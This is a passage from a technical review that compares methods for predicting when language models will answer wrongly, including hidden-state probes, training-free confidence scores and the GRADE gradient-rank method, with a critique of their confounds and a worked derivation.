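With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, the probe was 73.8 percent accurate. But the model answered only 27.5 percent of these questions correctly, so always predicting failure would have been 72.5 percent accurate. With Qwen2 7B, the probe and the constant prediction were both 72.7 percent accurate.

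The probe's predictions were still informative. Llama 3 8B was right about 54 percent of the time when the probe predicted success and 22 percent of the time when it predicted failure. This difference barely raises the probe's accuracy, because predicting success beats always predicting failure only if the model is right on more than half of those questions. On MMLU, where the model was right more often, the probe's accuracy was 72.0 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for the best constant prediction.

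Ni and colleagues also check the probe's prediction against multiple-choice versions of the question. They ask the model for ten possible answers and use them to build versions with two, four, six and eight options. If the probe predicts success on the original question but on none of the new versions, they change the prediction to failure. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, this raised the share of wrong answers detected from 86.7 to 91.5 percent. However, the method loses most of the speed advantage because the model has to generate the possible answers first.

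### Methods that need no training

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, start from a prompt that asks the model whether it can answer a question, yes or no. They don't let the model reply. Instead, they take a hidden state and apply the matrix that normally converts the last layer's output into scores for the next token. Comparing the scores for "Yes" and "No" gives a probability, P(YES). They repeat this at every layer for the last few tokens and add up the results:

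Internal Confidence = Σₙ Σₗ *w*ₙₗ P(YES | *h*ₙₗ)

Here *h*ₙₗ is the hidden state of token *n* at layer *l*, and *w*ₙₗ is its weight. Each weight is the product of a token factor and a layer factor, both proportional to exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance from the last token or the last layer. The last layer gets 72 percent of the weight, the one before it 27 percent and the third from last 1 percent. The same proportions apply to tokens. Although the formula covers all layers, 97 percent of the weight falls on the last two tokens at the last two layers.

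Internal Confidence, a weighted sum of P(YES) across tokens and layers, had an average AUROC over TriviaQA, GSM8K and a set of science questions of 0.60 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.64 for one with 8 billion and 0.67 for one with 14 billion. P(YES) at the last token and layer alone gave 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61, so the weighted sum helped the two larger models. With the largest model on GSM8K, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per question and had an AUROC of 0.67, while the best method that uses the model's answer took 25 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.69. The AUROC gap was larger on TriviaQA (0.72 against 0.78).

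The most informative layer isn't always near the end. On TruthfulQA, it was layer 7 in Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to find it, so the method loses the advantage of needing no labels. Wang and colleagues describe Internal Confidence as reading the last layer's hidden state at the last token, but that is plain P(YES). If they ran it this way, their comparison understates the full method's performance.

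Chain-of-Embedding, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, follows the hidden state through the model. It averages the vectors of all the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives a path from the input to the last layer. For each step it measures the distance *M* and the angle *A* between one average and the next. The simpler of its two scores is

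CoE-R = average over all steps of (*M* / *M*₀ − *A* / *A*₀)

where *M*₀ and *A*₀ are the distance and angle between the start and end of the path. Take a path in two dimensions that starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0, 1). If it passes through (1, 1), the score is 0.21. If it passes through (3, 3), the angles stay the same but the steps are longer, and the score is 2.05. A high score thus means a long detour with little turning, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues found to be more typical of right answers. Their second score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow with length *M* and angle *A*, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. This makes it less sensitive to one unusual step.

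Averaged over seven models, CoE-C had an AUROC of 0.75 in mathematics and 0.64 to 0.65 in reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. The best of ten other methods that need no labels reached 0.66 in mathematics and 0.55 to 0.59 in the other areas. CoE-R was less stable than CoE-C. In mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.38, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not, while CoE-C reached 0.77.

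The method needs no labels in use, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues used labels to design it. They compared right and wrong answers from one model and decided from this that distance should count in an answer's favour and angle against it. The comparison used four of the six question sets on which they tested the method.

### DRIFT

DRIFT uses hidden states from a single layer, but takes them from every token of the question. Bhatnagar and colleagues feed these vectors into a small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each token. On Qwen2.5-7B, using only the question, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on TriviaQA and 0.83 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for semantic entropy.

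Reading all the tokens contributed little to this, since a plain network that read only the last token had an AUROC 0.8 points lower. The choice of layer seems to matter more. The best layer ranged from about layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B to about layer 28 of 35 in Gemma 3 4B. The main results use the best-performing layer for each combination of model, question set and input, so they may slightly overstate performance.

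In a stricter test, the detector always used layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on one question set, then applied to another. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 without the answer, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with it. Some of the signal therefore carries over to new kinds of question.

Bhatnagar and colleagues estimate that detection adds less than 0.1 percent of the computation the model needs to generate one token. Their larger detectors, with up to 30 million parameters, would add more than that when used with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the amount would still be small.

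They also say that the detector finds cases where the model is uncertain but answers anyway, and misses mistakes in reasoning and false facts learned from the training data. Errors that the model repeats consistently could well be learned false facts, so a probe may miss the same errors as methods based on agreement across samples.

### Hidden knowledge

Testing whether models hold facts they don't express requires a definition of knowledge that applies to both hidden states and outputs, which Gekhman and colleagues give in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and define *K* as the share of pairs in which a scoring method rates the right answer higher. An external method may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method has a higher average *K* than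 every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

When asked who makes the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B favoured BMW. The two right and four wrong candidate answers form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by their probability of being generated puts the right answer first in three pairs (*K* = 0.375). Ranking by P(True) does so in five, and ranking by the probe's score does so in all eight.

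For the full test, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained a linear probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer to each. If the model had no information about a fact, its hidden states would give the probe nothing useful to learn from.

The probe had a higher *K* than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. The average advantage was 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B, 48 percent for Mistral 7B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test with Qwen3 32B, the advantage was 12.5 percent.

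These figures are good evidence that hidden states contain information that ordinary outputs don't reveal, but they may overstate how much. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers but compared it with only three external methods, none of which were trained. A model trained to judge its own answers might close part of the gap.

The practical benefit was also modest. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised the average share of correct answers from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, compared with 22.3 percent from choosing the most probable sample.

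Ranking the answers to one question also differs from detecting which questions a model can't answer. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. It ranked both above every wrong answer, but a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both.

Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe can classify single answers well by detecting uncertainty, because recognising a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. Such a probe may be good enough for deciding when to run a search, but it doesn't show that the model knows the right answer.

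### A signal the model does not act on

A signal that a probe can read may not affect whether the model answers. An informal experiment from 2026 compared a probe's accuracy with how often Llama 3.1 8B abstained on SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions of which about 30 percent have no definite answer. The unanswerable questions include hypothetical questions, matters of opinion and predictions about the future. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt at layer 15 separated them from the answerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so guessing gives 50 percent. The model abstained on only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions.

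The model also abstained on about 27 percent of the answerable questions, slightly more than on the unanswerable ones, so its abstentions were almost useless for telling the two groups apart. Among the unanswerable questions, those it declined looked slightly less unanswerable at layer 15, on average, than those it attempted. This suggests that the model wasn't simply applying too strict a threshold to the signal that the probe found, because then the declined questions would have looked more unanswerable.

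One possible reason is that training on human feedback rewards helpful-sounding replies over admissions of ignorance. Another is that the probe found something that only correlates with answerability, such as how plausible a question sounds. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it didn't test whether changing the signal changes the model's behaviour. A small model with 3 billion parameters classified which replies were abstentions, and a person checked only 15 of its classifications, so the abstention rates are approximate.

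The 97.4 percent is also weak evidence about knowledge gaps, because SelfAware's labels are the same for every language model. Its answerable questions come from sets such as TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and Llama 3.1 8B gets many such questions wrong. The experiment counted any refusal of an answerable question as unnecessary, but the model may have lacked the fact and been right to decline.

Questions that have no answer are probably also easier to detect than questions whose answers the model hasn't learned. A request to predict the future can be recognised whatever the model has learned, while two trivia questions of the same form can differ only in whether the model has learned the answer. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions also come from different sources, so a probe could separate them by subject or wording without any information about what the model has learned.

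## Do hidden-state probes read knowledge, or style and length?

A hidden state reflects everything the model has processed up to that token, including the question's subject, wording, length and format, and any document placed before it. A probe learns to use whatever part of this mixture predicts the label. If long questions tend to get wrong answers, a probe can reduce its loss by estimating length, and nothing in the training favours a signal about missing facts instead. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to hidden-state methods in general, and add that trivial changes to the input can therefore disrupt such a detector.

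An invented set of 100 questions shows how this could happen:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 40 | 10 |
| Long questions | 10 | 40 |

A detector that uses only length, and scores every short question above every long one, classifies 80 of the 100 questions correctly. Its AUROC is also 0.80. Of the 2,500 pairs that match a correctly answered question with a wrongly answered one, it orders 1,600 correctly and 100 incorrectly. The other 800 are ties, which count as half.

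If the test now keeps only ten correctly and ten wrongly answered questions of each length, 400 pairs remain. The detector ranks 100 of them correctly and 100 incorrectly, and ties on the other 200, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe that had learned only length would also fall to 0.5, while one with other information about the answers would stay above it.

Length could still be a useful predictor as long as new questions follow the same pattern, but that pattern may change. If an application starts adding a retrieved document to every prompt, all its inputs become long, and a length-based detector would flag almost every question even though the model has more information to answer with.

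### The evidence in GRADE

Wang and colleagues support their objection with a plot and a set of correlations. For the plot, they had a model answer questions with and without retrieved documents and took the last layer's hidden states. They plotted these with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Answers given with a document formed separate groups from those given without one, but right and wrong answers were mixed together.

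The t-SNE map shows that adding a document changes the hidden states a lot, which is a good reason to test a probe with and without the document. The states could still contain information about correctness that the map doesn't show, because t-SNE works from distances between states, and those distances mostly reflect whatever varies most.

Suppose one of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state is 1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, and the others vary independently of correctness and of each other, each with a standard deviation of 1. A probe could classify every answer correctly from that one number. But the typical distance between two states would be about 90.50 if both answers were right and 90.52 if one was wrong, a difference too small to see on a map of the states. If a document shifted 1,000 of the other numbers by 2, the typical distance between a state with the document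 and one without it would be about 110.

Something similar happens in real models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) plotted hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. The direction that a trained probe used to separate refusals from wrong answers did not lie in that plane.

Wang and colleagues' own results also show that a probe can detect information that isn't visible in the map. On HotpotQA, one of the question sets for which they retrieve documents, Align-P had an AUROC between 0.745 and 0.855 across the three models. Align-P uses a middle layer, whereas the map shows only the last one.

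Wang and colleagues measured how input length correlates with the rank of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states and gradient, using HotpotQA questions that the model still answered wrongly when it had a retrieved document. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span, and they used a smoothed version of it. The correlation with length was 0.59 for the rank of the hidden states, 0.36 for the rank of the gradient and 0.18 for the ratio of the two, which is the quantity GRADE uses.

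The 0.59 correlation is unsurprising, since the hidden-state matrix has one row for each token and its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. But the probes that Wang and colleagues criticise don't use this rank. Align-P and SAPLMA each read a single vector whose size doesn't depend on the prompt's length. That vector may still contain information about length, but these correlations don't measure it.

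The ratio's low correlation with length is limited evidence in GRADE's favour. All the questions in this test had wrong answers, so it can't show whether the ratio distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. A random score would have a correlation near zero with length and be useless as a detector. Neither the map nor the correlations measure style. Wang and colleagues' tests with paraphrased questions, and with documents added or removed, address the objection more directly.

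### Probes compared with the visible text

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) distinguishes between information about the question and information about the model, both of which are in the hidden state after the model reads a question. Only information about the model can show what that model has learned. Several studies from 2026 try to separate the two, mostly by giving a comparison classifier only the text.

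Knowledge is hardest to separate from style and length when each label comes from a different dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell whether Qwen3-14B was working on a deductive, inductive or abductive problem, taking each type from a different dataset. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was right every time. They then removed the part of each hidden state that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. A new probe trained on what remained was right about 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

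Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the original probe had detected only the format of the task. However, the deductive problems all came from one dataset, the inductive problems from another and the abductive problems from a third. Removing information about the dataset therefore also removes information about the type of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had found a real difference in reasoning. This design can't show whether the probe detected format or reasoning. Most tests of knowledge gaps largely avoid this problem because the right and wrong answers come from the same question set.

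Even within a single task, the text of an answer can reveal whether it is correct. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises. They compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For a model with 4 billion parameters, under strict grading, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probes. Combining the ten features with the hidden states brought no improvement.

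The text did so well because the models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions. Short factual answers contain much less evidence of failure, since "Belmopan" looks as complete as "Punta Gorda". This result is therefore mainly a warning about probes that read long answers.

The grading method can also produce a misleading signal. Villuri and colleagues first graded the conclusions by keyword overlap, which counted 15.7 percent as correct. Two language-model judges accepted only 5.5 percent under strict grading. Keyword overlap, like strict string matching, makes the label depend partly on how an answer is written. With the keyword labels, the probe scored 0.856 and the ten text features scored 0.870, and the effect persisted when they applied the classifiers to new kinds of problem. Wang and colleagues grade factual answers by exact match, which could cause the same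 problem for hidden-state and gradient detectors.

A probe that runs before the model answers can't use the answer's style, but it can still use the style of the question. Kazei compared a probe on the last token of the prompt with four classifiers that had no access to hidden states. These classifiers used the question's words or simple measurements, such as its length and whether it mentioned a year. Two of them also used the question's subject, and one of those two also had a human estimate of the question's difficulty.

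On 784 factual questions, the probe was 82.4 percent accurate at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly. Always predicting the more common outcome was 70.0 percent accurate. The best of the four classifiers that didn't use hidden states reached 80.0 percent, or 77.9 percent without the human estimate, so the hidden states added only 2.4 to 4.5 points. On obscure questions alone, the best text classifier was slightly more accurate than the probe, at 83.0 percent against 80.5.

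The hidden states were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or answer incorrectly. The probe was 89.4 percent accurate, compared with 82.0 percent for the best text classifier. Kazei explains that refusing is the model's own decision, so the hidden state must contain it, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

The refusal probe seems to have detected mostly the start of the reply. The model's refusals nearly always began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the tokens most closely associated with the probe's direction were versions of "as". When Kazei pushed the hidden state along a similar direction on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, 97 percent of the new replies opened like refusals, but only 30 percent were refusals. Pushing along the direction for correctness had no comparable effect.

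The gain for correctness is small for some models but not all. On balanced samples from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B added 21.3 and 24.9 points to the best text classifier. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gains were 9.6 and 4.4 points. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, more than Llama's 3 billion, gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Refusals explain little of it, since Llama's gains were still 17.7 and 20.8 points without them.

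Kazei suggests that the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. The model families differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible guess. Correctness probes added almost nothing on Qwen3-1.7B but a lot on Llama, so testing only one of them would have given a misleading result.

### Question difficulty as a rival explanation

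Word counts and length are a weak baseline for judging a probe. A classifier trained on these features from a few hundred questions can't tell that one novelist is famous and another obscure, but a language model's hidden states can contain this information. A probe could therefore do much better than the classifier just by recognising which questions are hard for most models.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) test this by using one model's hidden states to predict whether another model will be right. Their models come from the same three families as those in GRADE. To predict when Llama 3.1 8B would succeed, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's own hidden states for a set of questions and another on Gemma 2 9B's hidden states for the same questions. Gemma's hidden states can show that a question is difficult, but can't directly show what Llama has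 learned.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage over other models' states. For factual questions, including those in TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the other models' states did about as well for two of the three models. In mathematics they did as well for all three. This is partly because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones.

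Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states did better than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, by about 5 percent. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew towards the later ones, which would fit the model retrieving facts gradually. In mathematics there was still no advantage.

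This test probably exaggerates how much a model's own states reveal. If Gemma's hidden states contain a signal that Gemma will succeed, that signal also helps to predict Llama's success on the full test set, because the two models usually agree. On questions where they disagree, the same signal predicts the wrong outcome for Llama and lowers the score of the Gemma-based probe. This can happen only if hidden states contain model-specific information, so the test is still good evidence that such information exists for facts. In mathematics, a model's own states showed no advantage even though the test favours them.

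These results support a different objection from the one about style and length, which is that much of what a probe detects may be difficulty. Difficulty is not a trivial feature of the text, and detecting it can help in deciding when to run a search. But a detector of difficulty alone would fail to flag a well-known fact that a particular model had not learned, and it would keep flagging obscure facts after developers had trained the model on them.

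Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. The probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems, and Kirin tested it on answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

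On a first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Kirin then collected 1,164 new questions and combined the token probabilities with features such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. This combination reached 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states at 0.683. Using everything together gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain included zero. One of the added features was which option was correct, and a detector in use wouldn't have that information.

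However, when given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs, compared with 52 percent for the token probabilities and question features. This signal was also available in the text, since a classifier that used only word frequencies from the prompt and the same 48 tokens chose the right answer in 75 percent of the pairs.

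The signal also seems to depend on how quickly the model reaches an answer. In a larger sample of 237 pairs, the probe favoured the right answer 76 percent of the time when the wrong one stated its conclusion first, and 52 percent of the time otherwise. The probe may therefore have detected rushed reasoning. On GSM8K, it favoured the right answer in 53 percent of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance.

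A probe that reads only the question can't be tested this way, because it gives both answers the same score.

### Signals that surface features do not explain

Some tests show probes detecting information that simple features of the text can't supply. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises with 1,200 candidate conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each conclusion followed. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even though each test used a logical structure absent from the probe's training data. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a separate text encoder gave 0.642.

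Part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817. They therefore looked at false conclusions that used the same words as the true ones but swapped the roles, such as who did something and to whom. For these, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the probe had found information about whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

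Most of this information was also available in the model's output. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The model always answered "YES" because that score was higher on every question, even when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the output scores, so reading the hidden states added almost nothing.

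A second task removed all the clues from the candidate answers. The model received a list of moves on a grid, such as three units left and two units up, and had to judge whether a stated final position was correct. Each false position was the true end of another path with the same number of moves, so a probe given only the position had an AUROC of 0.500. On paths of two or three moves, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B reached 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the output scores. On longer paths, which the model could barely follow, the probe fell to 0.581 and the output scores to 0.538.

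These are good examples of probes detecting the result of a computation. But both tasks put all the necessary information in the prompt, so they test whether the model has worked something out, not whether it has learned a fact.

Another test uses queries with misleading wording. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a query needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change to an external system. They then wrote queries whose wording suggests the wrong label. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a search of live inventory, but the answer is in the query.

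On 220 such queries, the probes for four models got all three labels right 58 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 39 percent for three text classifiers. On ordinary queries, the probes were right 92.5 to 94.8 percent of the time and the text classifiers 83.3 to 86.0 percent. The misleading wording lowered the probes' accuracy by 30 to 34 points and the text classifiers' by 45 to 50, so the probes still depended heavily on wording, but much less than the classifiers did.

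Choo and colleagues show that hidden states contain a good deal of information about the meaning of a query, which counts against the idea that probes detect only style and length. But what a query requires is the same for every model, so their results don't show that a probe can identify which facts a particular model has learned.

### Controls for a convincing probe study

A study that claims to detect missing knowledge needs several controls:

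- **A strong text-only baseline.** On Kirin's first question set, the probe clearly beat a word-frequency classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.641. A fine-tuned language model that read the same text reached 0.770, slightly above the probe. Its AUROC fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each answer by the first conclusion it gave instead of the last, so researchers should also check that such a baseline is stable.
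- **Another model's hidden states.** This comparison shows how much of the score comes from difficulty, especially on questions where the two models disagree.
- **Matched questions.** Right and wrong answers should come from the same sources and have similar lengths and subjects. If the label and the source coincide completely, no statistical correction can separate them afterwards.
- **Reliable labels.** Graders should judge meaning, not just matching words.
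- **No answer in the input, if the probe is meant to predict success in advance.** In an earlier test, Kirin found that 56 percent of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion before the point where the probe's input ended. A probe could then succeed by checking the conclusion.
- **The model's output probabilities, with a fitted cut-off.** Without this baseline, a badly placed cut-off can look like hidden knowledge.

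The most direct test would keep the question fixed and change whether the model has the knowledge to answer it. Researchers could train a model on some of the facts it lacks and check whether the probe's scores rise for those facts but not for similar facts left out of training.

Gradient detectors need the same controls. GRADE also trains a classifier on labelled questions, but Wang and colleagues don't compare it with a method that uses only the question's text or signals from another model. GRADE divides one rank by another, which may reduce the effect of length, but part of its score could still come from detecting that a question is obscure.

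## The gradient-rank proposal: how it is computed and what it measures

GRADE measures how the model's weights would have to change, and uses this in place of the hidden-state vector that a probe reads. Wang and colleagues argue that hidden states show which knowledge a question has activated, but not whether the answer requires that knowledge. A gradient describes the change that would bring the model closer to producing a given target, so it should reflect what knowledge is missing.

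Wang and colleagues quantify this idea by counting the directions in the gradient, to represent the updates the model needs, and those in the hidden states, to represent the knowledge it has activated. They divide the first count by the second to estimate how much of the activated knowledge would need updating, so a high value should indicate a knowledge gap. They also expect the division to cancel much of the effect of input length, because a longer input adds directions to both counts.

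As support, the GRADE paper cites earlier methods that use gradients to find the weights that matter for particular knowledge. One of these, published by Kirkpatrick and colleagues in 2017, keeps a network from forgetting old tasks when it learns new ones. It is a precedent for using gradients but not for counting their directions, because it relies on the size of the gradients, which GRADE discards.

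### From the question to the gradient

GRADE begins with an ordinary forward pass, in which the model processes the question. It uses the MLP block in each layer, which in all three of the tested models computes

*h* = *f*(*x* *G*ᵀ) ⊙ (*x* *U*ᵀ)

*o* = *h* *W*ᵀ

Here *x* is the block's input, with one row per token. The weight matrices *G* and *U* expand each row, *f* is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies the two results number by number. The down-projection matrix *W* then compresses *h* into the block's output *o*. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token has 4,096 numbers in *x* and *o* and 14,336 in *h*. Wang and colleagues call the rows of *h* hidden states too, but "MLP vectors" is a clearer name because they are intermediate results inside the block, not the vectors that most probes read.

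The second step is to choose a loss. GRADE-pre runs before the model answers and uses the entropy of the next token, which needs no target. GRADE-pos runs after the model answers, takes that answer as a pseudo-label and sums −log *p* over its tokens.

A backward pass then calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each layer's output. For the MLP output, this gives the error signal Δ, which has one row of 4,096 numbers per token. If a token's row contains only zeros, a slight change to the MLP output at that token would not affect the loss. The gradient of the down-projection combines the error signals with the MLP vectors:

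*g* = Δᵀ*h* = Σₜ Δₜᵀ*h*ₜ

Each token *t* contributes the product of its error signal and its MLP vector to the gradient. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient has almost 59 million entries per layer, but for a ten-token question it is the sum of only ten such products. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the ten MLP vectors, so the gradient and the MLP vectors lie in the same space. Wang and colleagues base their method on this relationship.

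For long solutions, GRADE-pos splits the answer into steps at punctuation marks. For each step, it computes a loss over only that step's tokens and a gradient that also covers the question and all earlier steps. It then averages the results over the steps. The average can hide a single faulty step. If nine steps have a value of 0.5 and one has 0.9, the average is 0.54.

Each step needs its own backward pass. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that each pass added 0.063 seconds and increased memory use by 2.9 gigabytes, or 17 percent. A ten-step solution would therefore take about 0.6 seconds longer.

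### Counting directions with the stable rank

The ordinary rank of these gradients, which is an exact count of their directions, would mostly measure the length of the input, because it is almost the same as the number of tokens. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backward Lens* that the gradient of a weight matrix can't have a higher rank than the number of tokens in the input. They also measured the gradients for 100 prompts in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. For the first matrix in each MLP block, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5 percent of the time, except in the last layer.

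Wang and colleagues give a reason for avoiding the ordinary rank, which is that its value depends on a chosen cut-off. Singular values measure how large a matrix is in each direction, and the rank counts those that aren't zero. Computed matrices have many tiny singular values, so the cut-off determines which ones count as zero. For HotpotQA questions and a Llama 3 model, a cut-off of 10⁻⁴ gave a rank of 269, and 10⁻⁵ gave 299.

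The stable rank needs no cut-off. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, define it as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

stable rank = Σ *s*ᵢ² / *s*₁²

If a matrix has three equally large singular values and no others, its stable rank is 3. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, the stable rank is close to 1. A matrix with singular values of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on can have an ordinary rank of 100, but its stable rank is at most 4/3.

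Ipsen and Saibaba also describe the intrinsic dimension, which applies to symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. It is the sum of the unsquared eigenvalues divided by the largest one. GRADE uses both quantities and calls both stable rank.

### The rank ratio and the classifier

Before counting, GRADE projects the gradient onto the space that the MLP vectors span and expresses the result in terms of those vectors. It starts from *C*ₕ = *hh*ᵀ, a square table with the dot product of every pair of MLP vectors. It then computes

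C_g = C_h⁺ (*h* *g*ᵀ*g* *h*ᵀ) C_h⁺

where C_h is the same table and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. C_g also has one row and one column per token. If its eigenvalues from largest to smallest are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the two versions of GRADE count directions as follows:

- GRADE-pre: Σ λᵢ / λ₁
- GRADE-pos: Σ λᵢ² / λ₁²

The first formula is the intrinsic dimension of C_g and the second is its stable rank. The stable rank gives smaller directions less weight because it squares the eigenvalues. With eigenvalues of 10 and 5, the intrinsic dimension is 1.5 and the stable rank is 1.25. GRADE applies the same formula to C_h, then divides the gradient's count by that of the MLP vectors to get the layer's rank ratio.

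A ratio from GRADE-pre can't be compared directly with one from GRADE-pos because the formulas differ. The paper is also inconsistent about which formula GRADE-pos uses, since its appendix gives the version without squares in a passage on how GRADE-pos handles long answers.

The last step is a classifier, a small neural network trained on labelled questions. Its input is one ratio per layer, which makes 32 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. The network has layers of 256, 128, 64 and 32 units and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A question counts as answerable if the score is at least 0.5. With 32 inputs, the network has about 52,000 weights, more than ten times as many as a linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

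The classifier's small input is an advantage over hidden-state probes. Thirty-two ratios can hold far less information about a question's subject or wording than a hidden state's 4,096 numbers, so the classifier has fewer surface features to learn from. The question's length and difficulty could still affect the ratios, because both can change the whole pattern of a computation.

### The numerator depends only on the error signals

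The formula for C_g contains the gradient, the MLP vectors and two pseudo-inverses, which makes it hard to see what the eigenvalues describe. It has a much simpler form, which Wang and colleagues do not derive. Substituting *g* = Δᵀ*h* into the expression in brackets gives

*h* *g*ᵀ*g* *h*ᵀ = *hh*ᵀ ΔΔᵀ *hh*ᵀ = C_h ΔΔᵀ C_h

and therefore

C_g = C_h⁺C_h ΔΔᵀ C_hC_h⁺

If the tokens' MLP vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, C_h has an ordinary inverse. C_h⁺C_h and C_hC_h⁺ are then both the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to

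C_g = ΔΔᵀ

The MLP vectors no longer appear. ΔΔᵀ contains the dot products between the tokens' error signals, so the numerator of the rank ratio is the number of distinct directions among those signals.

The projection leaves the gradient unchanged, because the gradient already lies in the space of the MLP vectors. But writing the gradient in terms of those vectors separates the error signals from the MLP vectors they were multiplied by. The numerator therefore generally differs from the stable rank of the gradient, which depends on both the error signals and the MLP vectors.

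The linear independence condition is easy to meet for a short question, since a few dozen vectors with 14,336 numbers each are unlikely to be exactly dependent. Measurements by Katz and colleagues support this. They found gradients with a rank equal to the number of tokens, which is possible only if both the inputs to the weight matrix and the error signals are independent. However, they plotted this for the first matrix of the MLP block, and GRADE uses the last.

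With a long retrieved document in the prompt, some MLP vectors may be nearly linearly dependent. GRADE can then depend on the software's numerical cut-off for the pseudo-inverse, even though the stable rank itself has no cut-off. If the software treats some directions as zero, C_h⁺C_h removes certain combinations of tokens, and the numerator measures how many directions remain in the error signals.

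### A worked example

Take an input of three tokens, with MLP vectors of three numbers and error signals of two:

| Token | MLP vector | Error signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The MLP vectors are at right angles to one another, so C_h is diagonal, and its diagonal entries and eigenvalues are the vectors' squared lengths, 4, 1 and 1. For the error signals, ΔΔᵀ has the rows (4, 4, 0), (4, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and its eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 0. The eigenvalue 8 corresponds to the direction shared by the first two tokens' error signals, and the eigenvalue 1 to the direction of the third token's.

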